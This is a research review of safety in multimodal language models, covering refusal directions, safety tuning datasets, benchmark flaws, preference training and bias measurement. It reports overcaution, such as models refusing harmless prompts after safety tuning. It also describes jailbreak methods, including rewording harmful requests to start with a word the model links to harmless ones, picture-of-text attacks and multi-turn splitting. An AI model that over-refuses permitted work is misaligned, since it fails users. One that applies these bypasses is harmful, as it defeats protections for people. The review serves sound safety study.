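Zhang, Li and colleagues argue for the second explanation, and they tested it by intervening inside the four open models. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a vector for every token. The researchers took the vector of the last token as a summary of the request, then proceeded as follows:

1. Using text only, they compared harmless requests with harmful ones that the model had refused, and chose the layer where the two groups differed most.
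2. They subtracted the average vector of the harmless requests from that of the refused ones. This gave them a direction, d, which should lead from answering towards refusing.
3. They took 20 harmless requests with images and pushed the vector of each along d until the model refused. The median distance became the "refusal boundary" for requests with images.
4. They pushed 50 harmless image requests by that distance along d, in the opposite direction and at a right angle to d.

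| Direction of the push | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama-3.2-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards refusal | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| Away from refusal | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| At a right angle | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are refusal rates, and the requests were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse other than the push. The high rates in the first row are unsurprising because the researchers had set the distance of the push at the point where half of a similar sample refused, so a rate of around 50% was expected. The important result is the contrast with the other two rows, where a push of equal size in the wrong direction had little effect, so the refusals did not come from merely disturbing the model. A direction found without any images still controls refusal when an image is added.

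They also measured how many harmful requests lay on the refusal side of the boundary without any push. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell from 91.6% with text to 42.6% with images, and for Llama-3.2-Vision from 89.0% to 51.9%. For both LLaVA models, it fell from about 32% to almost zero. These shares roughly follow the refusal rates in the first experiment. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that harmful requests with images end up on the wrong side of an intact boundary. However, they showed only that the direction carries over from text to images. They calculated a separate boundary for each because the two kinds of request need pushes of different sizes.

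*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that refusal directions from text transfer to images without any multimodal training data, although Gemma 3 became less safe again when it was pushed too strongly along them. Earlier, Liu, Zhu and colleagues substantially reduced attack success just by adding an instruction to reject harmful questions. Since an instruction doesn't change a model's weights, the models must still have been able to refuse.

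But these interventions don't rule out forgetting. None of them compares a multimodal model with its own language model before visual tuning, so they can't measure what the tuning destroyed. LLaVA refused only 42% of harmful requests in text. Visual tuning may have removed its refusals of the rest, or its language model may never have refused them. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect the latter for LLaVA-NeXT, because its language model, Mistral, has weak safety training. The experiment also doesn't explain why the vectors shift. If a model only half understands the image, that alone might place the vector for a harmful request near those for harmless ones.

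### Restoring refusals without preferences

If refusal survives, developers should be able to bring it back without teaching the model again what is harmful. MMAligner, the training method that Zhang, Li and colleagues propose, attempts this with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. For each harmful request with an image, let δ be the distance by which its vector lies beyond the boundary, with a negative value if it falls short. The training then lowers

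loss = 0.5 · log(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 · max(0, δ)².

The first term pushes the vector across the boundary, and the second keeps it from going much further, because pushing it too far could garble the output. This training alternates with steps that keep the vectors of harmless requests where they were. Unlike the push in the experiment, MMAligner changes the model's weights, so it requires no extra step when someone uses the model.

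MMAligner raised the average refusal rate on the 772 test requests from 38% to 99.8%. Ordinary supervised tuning on the same small set of harmful requests reached 67%. MMAligner lowered scores on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by only about 1.1%, and no model refused more than 3.3% of harmless image requests. However, the broad definition of refusal inflates the result. In two published examples, the trained LLaVA-NeXT describes the image instead of declining, which counts as a refusal under the judge's instructions. The improvement is still large, and it required no human or automated preferences between answers.

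One of the paper's robustness tests unexpectedly supports the forgetting explanation. Zhang, Li and colleagues took the repaired models and tuned them for five passes on 1,000 random examples from LLaVA's ordinary instruction data. The average refusal rate fell from 99.8% to 83% for MMAligner, and from 67% to 44% for ordinary supervised safety tuning. A third method, which had reached 100% by making models refuse almost indiscriminately, fell to 40%. So the kind of visual tuning that Ye and colleagues blame reduces refusals, at least those a model learned recently from a small amount of data. Refusals learned during a language model's much longer training may be more durable.

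The same model can therefore lose some of its ability to refuse and also fail to use what remains when an image is added. The gap in refusals between text and image requests is better evidence of the second problem, because a model that refuses a request in text still has the ability to refuse it.

### Models with preference training

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash lost 26 and 22 points when part of the request moved into an image. OpenAI and Google disclose little about how they trained these models, but both have long used preference training for their chatbots. Qwen2.5-VL lost 32 points even though its training included DPO, a form of preference training, so a missing preference stage can't explain its loss.

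The number of remaining refusals may still matter. The two LLaVA models refused at most 4% of image requests in the first experiment, while the other four models refused 47% to 57%. Those four also refused text requests much more often, so their advantage is not specific to images. Preference training could explain it, but so could safety examples in supervised tuning, a better language model or, for the two commercial models, filters outside the model. None of these comparisons is between models that differ only in preference training.

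### When text is more dangerous

Images don't always make a model less safe. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had 26 professional testers write 726 attack prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half were text-only and half equivalent versions with an image. The researchers tested four models in the first phase and gave the same prompts to a successor of each in the second. People rated how harmful each answer was on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had produced it. The table shows attack success rates from the paper's appendix.

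| Models, first and second phase | First, with image | First, text only | Second, with image | Second, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 9% | 30% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 61% | 63% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 47% | 31% | 35% | 33% |

In the first phase, text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often on average than prompts with images, at about 34% versus 31%. The paper says this held for every model, but Qwen VL Plus was clearly more vulnerable with images. The main text and the appendix give different rates. For GPT-4o, for example, the main text reports 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, which would reverse the finding for that model. The appendix is probably right, since the paper's statistical analysis of the individual ratings agrees with it on which form of prompt was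 more harmful for each of the four models.

By the second phase, most of the difference had disappeared, and only Pixtral Large was still much more vulnerable to text. The overall rate rose from 19% to 27% for the GPT models and from 9% to 19% for the Claude models, while it fell by 7 points for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, so part of their increase may come from trying to answer more requests. A different group of people rated the second phase, but stricter raters alone could not explain why some models got worse and others better. Ford and colleagues could access the models only through the developers' interfaces, so they could not connect any of these changes to a stage of training.

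Yu and colleagues name Pixtral 12B as one of six models that had no rigorous preference stage. It was the most vulnerable model in the first phase, but it was almost equally vulnerable with and without images. Its main problem was therefore that it refused too little in general, rather than that its refusals failed when an image was present. GPT-4o and Claude did far better, though they differ from Pixtral in much more than preference training.

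### Where the harmful words are

The design of the prompts helps explain why these results differ from the large losses on MM-SafetyBench. In 211 of the 363 image prompts that Ford and colleagues used, the image was harmless and the text was harmful, so the model could recognise the danger from the words alone. MM-SafetyBench removes the key phrase from the text, so a model that learned to refuse from text has less to respond to.

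*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a test of ten models. When the text itself was harmful, five models refused more than 90% of requests whether they received a harmful image, a blank one or none. Results for the others varied. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate dropped from 90.7% to 76.9% with a harmful image, and in about half of the cases that changed, the model mentioned the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 85.6% without an image to between 88% and 99% with one.

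When the text was neutral and only the image was harmful, refusal rates depended on the kind of image. Models refused between 10% and 93% of requests with photographs and similar images, and between 61% and 100% of requests with images of harmful text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% and 89.2%, respectively. Models can therefore apply refusals learned from text to words in an image, but they do so less reliably when they have to recognise the harm from what a picture shows.

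An image without any content can even make a model more cautious. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, kept the text of each request the same and attached a blank white image. They gave each model 100 questions that sound harmful but are not, all about deception or harassment:

| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
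| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

Adding a blank image raised the refusal rate on neutral questions by no more than 2 points in three of the four models. It also lowered the attack success rate on harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. But the extra caution varied with the colour and size of the blank image, so it did not depend on any real information about risk. Among open models, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose by about 30 points, three others showed no such increase, and in two the effect was reversed.

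Zhang, Li and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a blank image was enough to make a model give a harmful answer, so the effect of merely adding an image seems to vary by model. The losses on MM-SafetyBench involve a different problem, recognising a harmful request when the text contains only part of it. Supervised tuning could in principle teach this if the examples included such requests, and preference training without them could fail to.

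## Safety examples in supervised tuning and malicious prompts unlike them

Developers can't write a training example for every harmful request, so a model's safety depends on how it handles requests the examples don't cover. One argument is that it will often comply. The supervised loss covers only the prompts in the data, and ordinary data pairs almost every prompt with a helpful answer. Developers can add refusals, but a model may learn to recognise the harmful examples by superficial features such as their wording. A malicious prompt in a new form lacks those features, so the model would answer it like any other request.

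### Prompts outside the data

The claim about the loss is true by definition, because the loss adds up terms only for the example answers. Two models with the same loss can therefore respond in opposite ways to a prompt outside the data. But that applies to harmless prompts too, yet tuned models routinely answer questions they never saw in training. We can't predict from the loss alone whether a model will refuse a new harmful request, because that depends on the pattern it learned from its examples.

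Refusals can carry over to new topics. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested this with VLGuard, their set of safety examples for multimodal models. They tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 VLGuard images after removing everything related to privacy, and the model still refused all the privacy-related requests in the harmful-image part of their test. However, GPT-4 with vision had written both the training and the test requests, about images from the same collections, so the test requests had a familiar form despite the new topic.

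### How ordinary data affects refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA-7B, a text-only model that had only been pre-trained, on 20,000 general instructions. This tuning did not teach the model to refuse malicious instructions. When they read its first 50 responses to such instructions, they found 44 unsafe.

Multimodal models usually start from a language model that already refuses some requests, so developers also need to know how many of those refusals remain after tuning. The experiments on refusal directions did not measure this. Zong and colleagues did, by giving the same text-only requests from two test sets to multimodal models and their original language models. AdvBench contains harmful instructions, which they tried alone and with an added line that pushes the model to comply. XSTest contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones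 that sound harmful, such as how to shoot a photo.

The table shows the share of requests each model answered. A response counted as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. "Cleaned data" is a version of LLaVA that the researchers retrained after removing harmful training samples.

| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench, with pressure | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
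| Vicuna-7B | 3.3% | 69.4% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built on Vicuna-7B | 6.5% | 78.3% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.8% | 73.3% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.4% | 49.8% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, built on Vicuna-13B | 2.1% | 74.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.7% | 63.5% | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
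| MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama-2-7B-Chat | 19.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

All three multimodal models answered more requests of every kind than their language models did, including harmless ones. Visual tuning therefore made them more willing to answer in general, as one would expect if ordinary data teaches compliance. The results also confirm that visual tuning removes some refusals, though LLaVA's refusal rate on plain AdvBench requests fell by only 2 to 3 points. That drop seems too small to explain how LLaVA behaves when given an image. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 87% of VLGuard's harmful instructions about harmless images, and the ten models that Zong and colleagues tested on these instructions answered between 62% and 99%.

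Some of the lost refusals may be due to harmful samples in the training data. The classifier Llama Guard flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's data, including explicit sexual material, insults to religions and jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a model's refusals). After these were removed, the smaller LLaVA regained 4 of the 17 points it had lost on harmful XSTest prompts, and the larger one regained 3.5 of its 4.5. But when Llama Guard, rather than the list of phrases, was used to judge the answers, the smaller model's share of harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests rose from 6.9% to 9.4% after the removal.

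Another comparison gives clearer evidence that these few samples mattered. Zong and colleagues also trained LLaVA with LoRA, which leaves the language model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The LoRA version of the smaller model answered 10.6% of AdvBench requests when trained on the original data and 6.0% when trained on the cleaned data, where the fully tuned version scored about the same. Zong and colleagues suspect that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones. Their result also conflicts with Ye and colleagues' view that refusals weaken more when developers update more parameters.

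Cleaning the training data didn't make any of the models as safe as the language model it was built on. The remaining loss of safety could come from harmless training data or from harmful samples that Llama Guard missed.

### Adding a few thousand refusals

The obvious remedy is to include refusals in the tuning data, as VLGuard does. Its training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, from sources that include hateful memes, private photographs and deceptive advertisements. Each harmless image comes with one harmless instruction and one harmful one, and each harmful image comes with a single instruction and a refusal. The set contains about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs in four broad categories: privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech.

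Zong and colleagues either mixed these examples into LLaVA's ordinary tuning data, where they made up 0.3% of the total, or tuned the finished model on them together with 5,000 ordinary examples. The second method took less than an hour on two data-center graphics processors. The table shows the share of harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered.

| Test | Original | VLGuard mixed in | VLGuard afterwards |
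|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, harmful instruction and harmless image | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| VLGuard, harmful image | 72.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvBench | 6.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| AdvBench, with pressure | 78.3% | 10.6% | 13.1% |

The two VLGuard tests closely resemble the training data, but the other three don't. FigStep turns harmful requests into pictures of text, and VLGuard was not built around such attacks. LLaVA still refused all 500 requests, and Llama Guard's judgments gave the same result. This is the best evidence against the argument that refusals learned through supervised tuning fail on new forms of attack.

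The zero score on FigStep doesn't show that the model recognised the harm in the pictures. All the FigStep questions are harmful, so a model that had learned to refuse any instruction presented as a picture of text would also score zero. On other tests, the tuned LLaVA still answered more than 10% of the AdvBench requests that came with pressure to comply, and MiniGPT-v2 still failed to refuse 10% to 12% of VLGuard's harmful images. When Zong and colleagues used the tuned model's weights to construct adversarial images, its answers became more toxic, though less so than the original model's under the same attack.

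Bianchi and colleagues had found a similar effect in text-only models. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary training examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. With only 100 safety examples, the model's responses became less harmful on average, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to make them substantially less harmful. Scores on general language tests hardly changed.

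### Refusals that depend on wording

A model can do well on its safety examples without learning what makes a request harmful. Suppose a tuning set has 1,000 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, and 1,000 harmless ones, of which 900 are questions. The rule "refuse commands and answer questions" gives the right response to 1,900 of the 2,000, or 95%. Training could greatly reduce the loss by teaching the model this rule, but the model would then answer harmful questions and refuse harmless commands.

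Bianchi and colleagues tested whether safety tuning carries over to differently phrased prompts in text-only models. They took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers and used GPT-3.5 to turn them into commands. They then trained some models on safety data with the questions, some with the commands and some with an equal mixture. The models trained only on questions complied with harmful commands more often than the other two groups. These models were still fairly safe on average, so their refusals carried over in part, but a change in grammatical form alone weakened them. The mixture worked about as well as commands alone, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem by varying how the examples are phrased.

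In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in VLGuard by counting the first words of its requests. More than 80% of the harmless requests start with the same question word, while another first word occurs only in harmful ones. VLGuard pairs the same harmless image with both a harmless and a harmful instruction, so a model has to use the text to decide which one to refuse, and the first word is an easy feature to learn.

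To test whether a tuned model relied on this cue, Chen and colleagues rephrased VLGuard's harmful test requests to open with the word common among harmless ones. The model was LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard mixed into its training data. The attack success rate rose from nearly zero to 29% with one rephrasing per request, passed 50% with three, and approached 90% with many more. Paraphrases without the word remained ineffective, so neither rewording nor repeated attempts alone can explain the result. The model also refused harmless requests when they were changed to open with a word it had learned to associate with refusals.

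These results show that wording influences the model's refusals, but they don't show that it is the only influence. The model still refused 71% of the harmful requests after one rephrasing. Rewriting the requests to fit a new opening may also have made some of them milder.

The same tuned model refused all of the FigStep prompts but answered many of the rephrased requests, although both differ from VLGuard's examples. A new form is therefore not enough to get past a model's refusals. The rephrased requests may have succeeded because they looked like the harmless examples, while FigStep's pictures of text did not. If so, the original argument needs correcting, because the most dangerous new prompts are those that share surface features with requests the model has learned to answer. Developers can look for some of these features in their own data.

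Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which trains a model against harmful answers instead of towards refusals. One of their two methods, negative preference optimization, keeps only the part of the DPO comparison that makes a bad answer less likely. The other disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful content. Neither method pairs requests with refusals, so the model is less likely to learn to associate a request's opening word with refusing. Chen and colleagues report that unlearning lowered attack success by up to 60.27% and unnecessary refusals by more than 84.20%. Nobody had to rank answers to achieve this, so the result doesn't show that human preferences are needed.

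### Safety tests that give away the harm

*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many tests of multimodal safety may also overstate what safety tuning achieves, because the text of a request often describes the harmful content of the image. If a picture shows illegal gambling and the question also mentions it, the model can refuse without using the picture.

They measured this on four benchmarks by using a version of Llama Guard that accepts images to classify each request as harmful or not, first with its image and then as text alone. The first column gives the share of all requests classified as harmful with the image, and the second gives the share classified as harmful both times.

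| Benchmark | With the image | Both with the image and as text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% |
| JailbreakV, plain requests | 65.36% | 65.00% |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91% | 30.00% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% |

Nearly every request that the classifier judged harmful with its image was also judged harmful without it. But a classifier whose output depended little on images would produce the same pattern. There are also doubts about this classifier's accuracy. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe RLHF-V* that, on another dataset, it classified only 64% of cases correctly and wrongly flagged 71% of the safe ones. Hu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and their published examples directly show the overlap between text and image.

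Hu and colleagues found that safety tuning on text alone was enough to pass benchmarks in which the text of a request reveals the harm. After supervised tuning on text-only safety examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to 96.4% of SafeBench requests and 99.6% of VLSafe requests, up from 50.6% and 25.3%. Tuning on images and text together gave 99.2% and 96.0%.

Zong and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. When they tuned the same model on the text-only examples from Bianchi and colleagues, it still answered 87.0% of FigStep requests and 85.1% of VLGuard's harmful instructions about harmless images. The results differ partly because the harm appears in different places. SafeBench is FigStep's set of questions, but in the example Hu and colleagues show, the accompanying text repeats what the picture contains, whereas the FigStep attack puts harmless-looking text beside the picture.

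But this can't explain the result on VLGuard's harmful instructions, where the text itself asks for something the model should refuse. Many of those instructions are relatively mild, such as requests for personal details about people in a photograph. The text-only examples may not have covered them. The two teams' results therefore leave some doubt about how far text-only tuning protects a multimodal model, even when the harm is in the text.

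Hu and colleagues built VLSBench to test models on requests whose text doesn't reveal the harm. It contains 2,241 requests in six categories, including violence, self-harm and privacy. The researchers used language models to write harmful questions about images and then reword them to look harmless. They paired each question with a generated or existing image that makes the request dangerous, and removed pairs that didn't match or were safe. Text-only tuning did worse on this benchmark than tuning on images and text. None of the methods they tried made the models reliably safe, and the benchmark was also difficult for GPT-4o.

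The problem doesn't affect all older benchmarks equally. Ji and colleagues gave two models the text of each request, first without its image and then with it:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with image | Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | Qwen2-VL-7B, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 21.3% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 4.1% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| BeaverTails-V | 34.9% | 56.5% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

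The figures are attack success rates as judged by GPT-4o. In tests by Ji and colleagues, who built BeaverTails-V, adding the image nearly doubled LLaVA's rate on SPA-VL and made it more than five times as high on MM-SafetyBench. These increases are too large to support the team's conclusion that images have little influence on harm in these two older benchmarks. A good result on MM-SafetyBench is therefore harder to dismiss as a response to the text alone.

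VLGuard's harmful-image test is also less open to this criticism, because the instruction paired with a harmful image can itself be harmless. But the example answer for a harmful image is always a refusal, so a model could score well by refusing every question about such an image, including legitimate ones. A user who asks why a meme is offensive might then get no answer.

### Refusals of harmless requests

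Zong and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals with the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 22 of them. After tuning on VLGuard alone, it refused 146 (58%), including questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples cut refusals of harmless XSTest prompts to 48, or 19%, compared with 26% for Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA. Text-only examples worked equally well. But the model also became slightly less safe, answering 6% of the harmful XSTest prompts when it had previously answered none. XSTest has no images, so these numbers don't show how often the tuned model refuses harmless questions about pictures.

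The text-only models of Bianchi and colleagues had more trouble with harmless prompts. After tuning on 20,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 safety examples, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless prompts as dangerous. Safety examples made up about 9% of that data, a much smaller share than in the tuning run that Zong and colleagues balanced with 5,000 ordinary examples, so the number of refusals can't be the only cause. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. VLGuard's harmless instructions about the same images may have helped supply that contrast, although LLaVA also started from a language model that had already learned something about when to refuse.

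Safety tuning can affect other abilities too. Zong and colleagues found almost no loss in their tests of image understanding. LLaVA's average score rose from 61.4 to 62.8 after tuning with VLGuard and ordinary examples. Hu and colleagues found that supervised safety tuning on images and text lowered scores on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, from 29.8 to 25.8 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 53.8 to 30.3 for Qwen2-VL-7B. DPO lowered them less, to 27.4 and 45.4.

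### Supervised and preference training on the same models

Hu and colleagues also compare supervised tuning with preference training, starting from the same models. The table shows the share of safe responses to the part of JailbreakV that disguises harmful requests with known attack methods.

| Safety training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 37.9% | 84.3% |
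| Supervised, images and text | 66.1% | 62.9% | 100% |
| DPO, images and text | 96.1% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Supervised, text only | 93.2% | 100% | 98.2% |
| DPO, text only | 85.9% | 84.6% | 96.8% |

With images and text, DPO led supervised tuning by about 30 points on both LLaVA models. On undisguised harmful requests, both methods made at least 97% of responses safe. These results would be expected if supervised refusals were fragile when the form of a request changes.

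The other rows make that explanation less convincing. Supervised tuning on text alone did better than DPO on text alone for all three models, and on Qwen2-VL it also did better with images. The larger LLaVA's 100% may be wrong, since the average published beside it implies about 91%, but that would still be higher than the 84.6% for DPO. So the supervised loss doesn't prevent a model from learning to resist these attacks. The training data could also explain the large gap with images, because Hu and colleagues took their supervised method from the VLGuard study and their DPO method from SPA-VL, a large preference dataset.

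Preference data can contain misleading cues as well. Chen and colleagues found that the question word common in VLGuard's harmless requests also dominates SPA-VL, where it begins many harmless and harmful requests. They argue that preference training reinforces the preferred refusals but leaves the word associated with unsafe answers.

Ji and colleagues tried to separate safety from helpfulness. Ordinary preference data records which of two answers is better overall, even if the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. For BeaverTails-V, they collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety, apparently using GPT-4o as the annotator. They then trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. Their method, Safe RLHF-V, looks for the most helpful model whose expected harm stays within a limit. With a limit of zero, the problem is

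minimise over the model, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −R + λ · C.

R is the average helpfulness score and C is the average harm score. λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm. It rises while the model exceeds the harm limit and falls once the model is within it. Ji and colleagues also cap λ, because training could otherwise collapse.

Researchers compared Safe RLHF-V with other kinds of preference training on LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4o judged whether each trained model's answers were safer than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means it found no overall difference in safety.

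| Preference training | BeaverTails-V | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 56.2% | 68.7% | 34.1% | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 43.5% | 51.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| DPO on helpfulness | 23.5% | 52.9% | 49.1% | 44.1% |
| DPO on safety | 79.3% | 76.6% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| Safe RLHF-V | 57.9% | 72.0% | 62.0% | 61.1% |

The effect depended on what the preferences were about. RLHF-V (Yu, Yao and colleagues) and LLaVA-RLHF (Sun and colleagues), both developed mainly to reduce hallucination, made the model less safe on some benchmarks. After DPO on helpfulness preferences, the model lost more than three quarters of the safety comparisons on BeaverTails-V. DPO on safety preferences improved all four results. Safe RLHF-V improved safety less, but its answers also won between 61% and 81% of the helpfulness comparisons.

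MM-RLHF, which contributors to Yu and colleagues' survey built, shows the same pattern. When Ji and colleagues used it to train three models on helpfulness, the models won only 37% to 44% of safety comparisons on VLSBench. When they trained one of the three, LLaVA-1.6-7B, on safety instead, it won 72.2%, compared with 53.4% for Safe RLHF-V. The safety-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B won 70.3% of safety comparisons on SPA-VL but only 36.9% of helpfulness comparisons on VLGuard. A preference stage can therefore make a model safer or less safe, and making it safer can also make it less helpful.

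These experiments don't show that preferences are necessary, or how much comparing answers helps, because Ji and colleagues did not tune a copy of the same model on the preferred safe answers alone. Win rates also don't measure how much harm remains. A model that gives vague harmful instructions can win against one that gives detailed harmful instructions and still be unsafe.

The cost model used to judge safety during training is another weak point. Safety was harder to learn from comparisons than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the cost model identified the safer answer only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance, while the reward model identified the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time. With 30,000 comparisons, the cost model's accuracy rose to 80.4%, still below the reward model's 86.3%.

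### Attackers who adapt

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) covers both supervised safety tuning and preference training but does not rank one above the other. It sorts defences into safety tuning, preference training and methods that need no further training, such as filters. It then checks whether each defence is prepared for threats in any kind of input, treats images and text together, and intervenes inside the model. VLGuard, a supervised dataset, and SPA-VL, a preference dataset, both meet the first two criteria but not the third, so by these criteria preference data has no general advantage over supervised data.

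Li, Zhao and colleagues are more critical of how researchers test defences. Many studies use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can study a defence and change tactics. The VLGuard requests that Chen and colleagues rephrased after examining the training data show how much adapting to a defence can matter.

The survey recommends automated agents that search for new attacks, so that developers can use the results to improve their defences. In supervised tuning, each successful attack could become a new example with a refusal as its answer. In preference training, the harmful answer could become the rejected answer in a pair. Both methods would train the model on more varied requests. Developers would also need to include harmless requests in the same forms, or the model might learn to refuse those forms altogether.

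Attackers can also spread a harmful purpose over several turns of a conversation. VLGuard and VLSBench consist of single requests, so a model can do well on both and still fail when each message looks harmless on its own.

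## Social bias after instruction tuning

A model that refuses every harmful request can still treat people unequally when it answers ordinary questions, such as whether someone in a photograph would make a good manager. Safety examples don't directly address this, because such questions don't call for a refusal. Unlike a hallucination, a biased answer may also closely match the training examples.

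### Comparing answers about different people

To measure social bias, researchers show a model pictures of people from different groups, ask the same question about each picture and turn the answers into scores. A score can be a rating, the probability of "yes", or a measure of how positive or offensive a text is. The gap between two groups is

gap = mean score for group A − mean score for group B.

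The cleanest comparison uses counterfactual pictures, which show the same scene and differ only in the person's apparent gender, race or age. Suppose a model receives four such pairs with the question "Would this person make a good manager?" and the score is its probability of answering "yes". These numbers are invented:

| Scene | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen | 0.55 | 0.50 |
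| Hospital | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Building site | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.625 | 0.550 |

The gap is 0.625 − 0.550 = 0.075, in favour of men.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair. If the model refuses every question, its probability of "yes" is zero for everyone, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero if it always answers "yes", so a strong yes bias can hide social bias. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. A model that favours men by 0.2 for "engineer" and women by 0.2 for "nurse" has an average gap of zero, so researchers need to look at each question separately.

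### Brief coverage in the surveys

*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews benchmarks for multimodal models and covers bias in a single paragraph. Only one of the three benchmarks in that paragraph, VLBiasBench, concerns social bias. The other two test whether models do worse on images from some regions, and whether they rely on misleading associations, such as assuming any room with a microwave is a kitchen. Fu and colleagues report that open models such as LLaVA show varying degrees of social bias, while Google's Gemini consistently shows little. They infer a "huge gap" between open and closed models, but they give no figures and don't link social bias to any stage of training.

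*VLBiasBench* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models and two closed ones with 46,848 generated images. It covers nine categories, including age, race, religion and disability, and two combinations of categories. In one part, the model writes a story about the person in the picture, and a program scores the story's sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The gap between groups is the highest group average minus the lowest.

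Wang and colleagues first asked for a story, but most models only described the picture. So the final prompt, in the example they give for race, tells the model to use the person's racial information and encourages an emotional tone. The scores therefore reflect what a model writes when told to focus on race, which may differ from what it writes without that instruction.

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides equally thin evidence. These models take speech and other sounds as input, and a voice can reveal a speaker's age, gender or accent. The survey's two short passages on fairness mention a handful of studies without giving figures. One, MedVoiceBias, found that models' clinical decisions depended partly on cues such as the age suggested by a patient's voice. Another, BiasInEar, found that models were particularly sensitive to the language of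 a question and to the order of the answer options, though sensitivity to option order is not a social bias. Luo and colleagues add that existing defences for audio models mostly target jailbreaks and hardly cover bias.

### Counterfactual pictures of people at work

Individual audits are much more detailed. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), Howard, Fraser and colleagues used about 171,000 generated images of people in various occupations. The images come in sets of 10, 12 or 30 that show the same scene but vary two of three attributes: race, gender and physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). They tested five open models, plus GPT-4o on a smaller sample, and collected more than 57 million answers. In one prompt, they asked for five keywords describing the person's characteristics.

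The Perspective classifier scored the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1. For each set of pictures, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest. With the keyword prompt and sets that varied gender and physical characteristics, the average difference ranged from 0.14 to 0.23 across the open models. In the tenth of sets with the largest differences, the difference was at least 0.30 to 0.42, depending on the model.

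Some of this difference would appear even without bias, because a model's answers vary by chance and the measure compares only the highest and lowest scores. Larger sets also have more extreme values, so if scores followed a bell curve, the difference between highest and lowest would be about a third larger for 30 pictures than for 10. The open models' average differences were 24% to 36% larger in the 30-picture sets, which varied race and physical characteristics, than in the 10-picture sets. The number of pictures alone could explain that increase, so it doesn't show that race adds to the bias.

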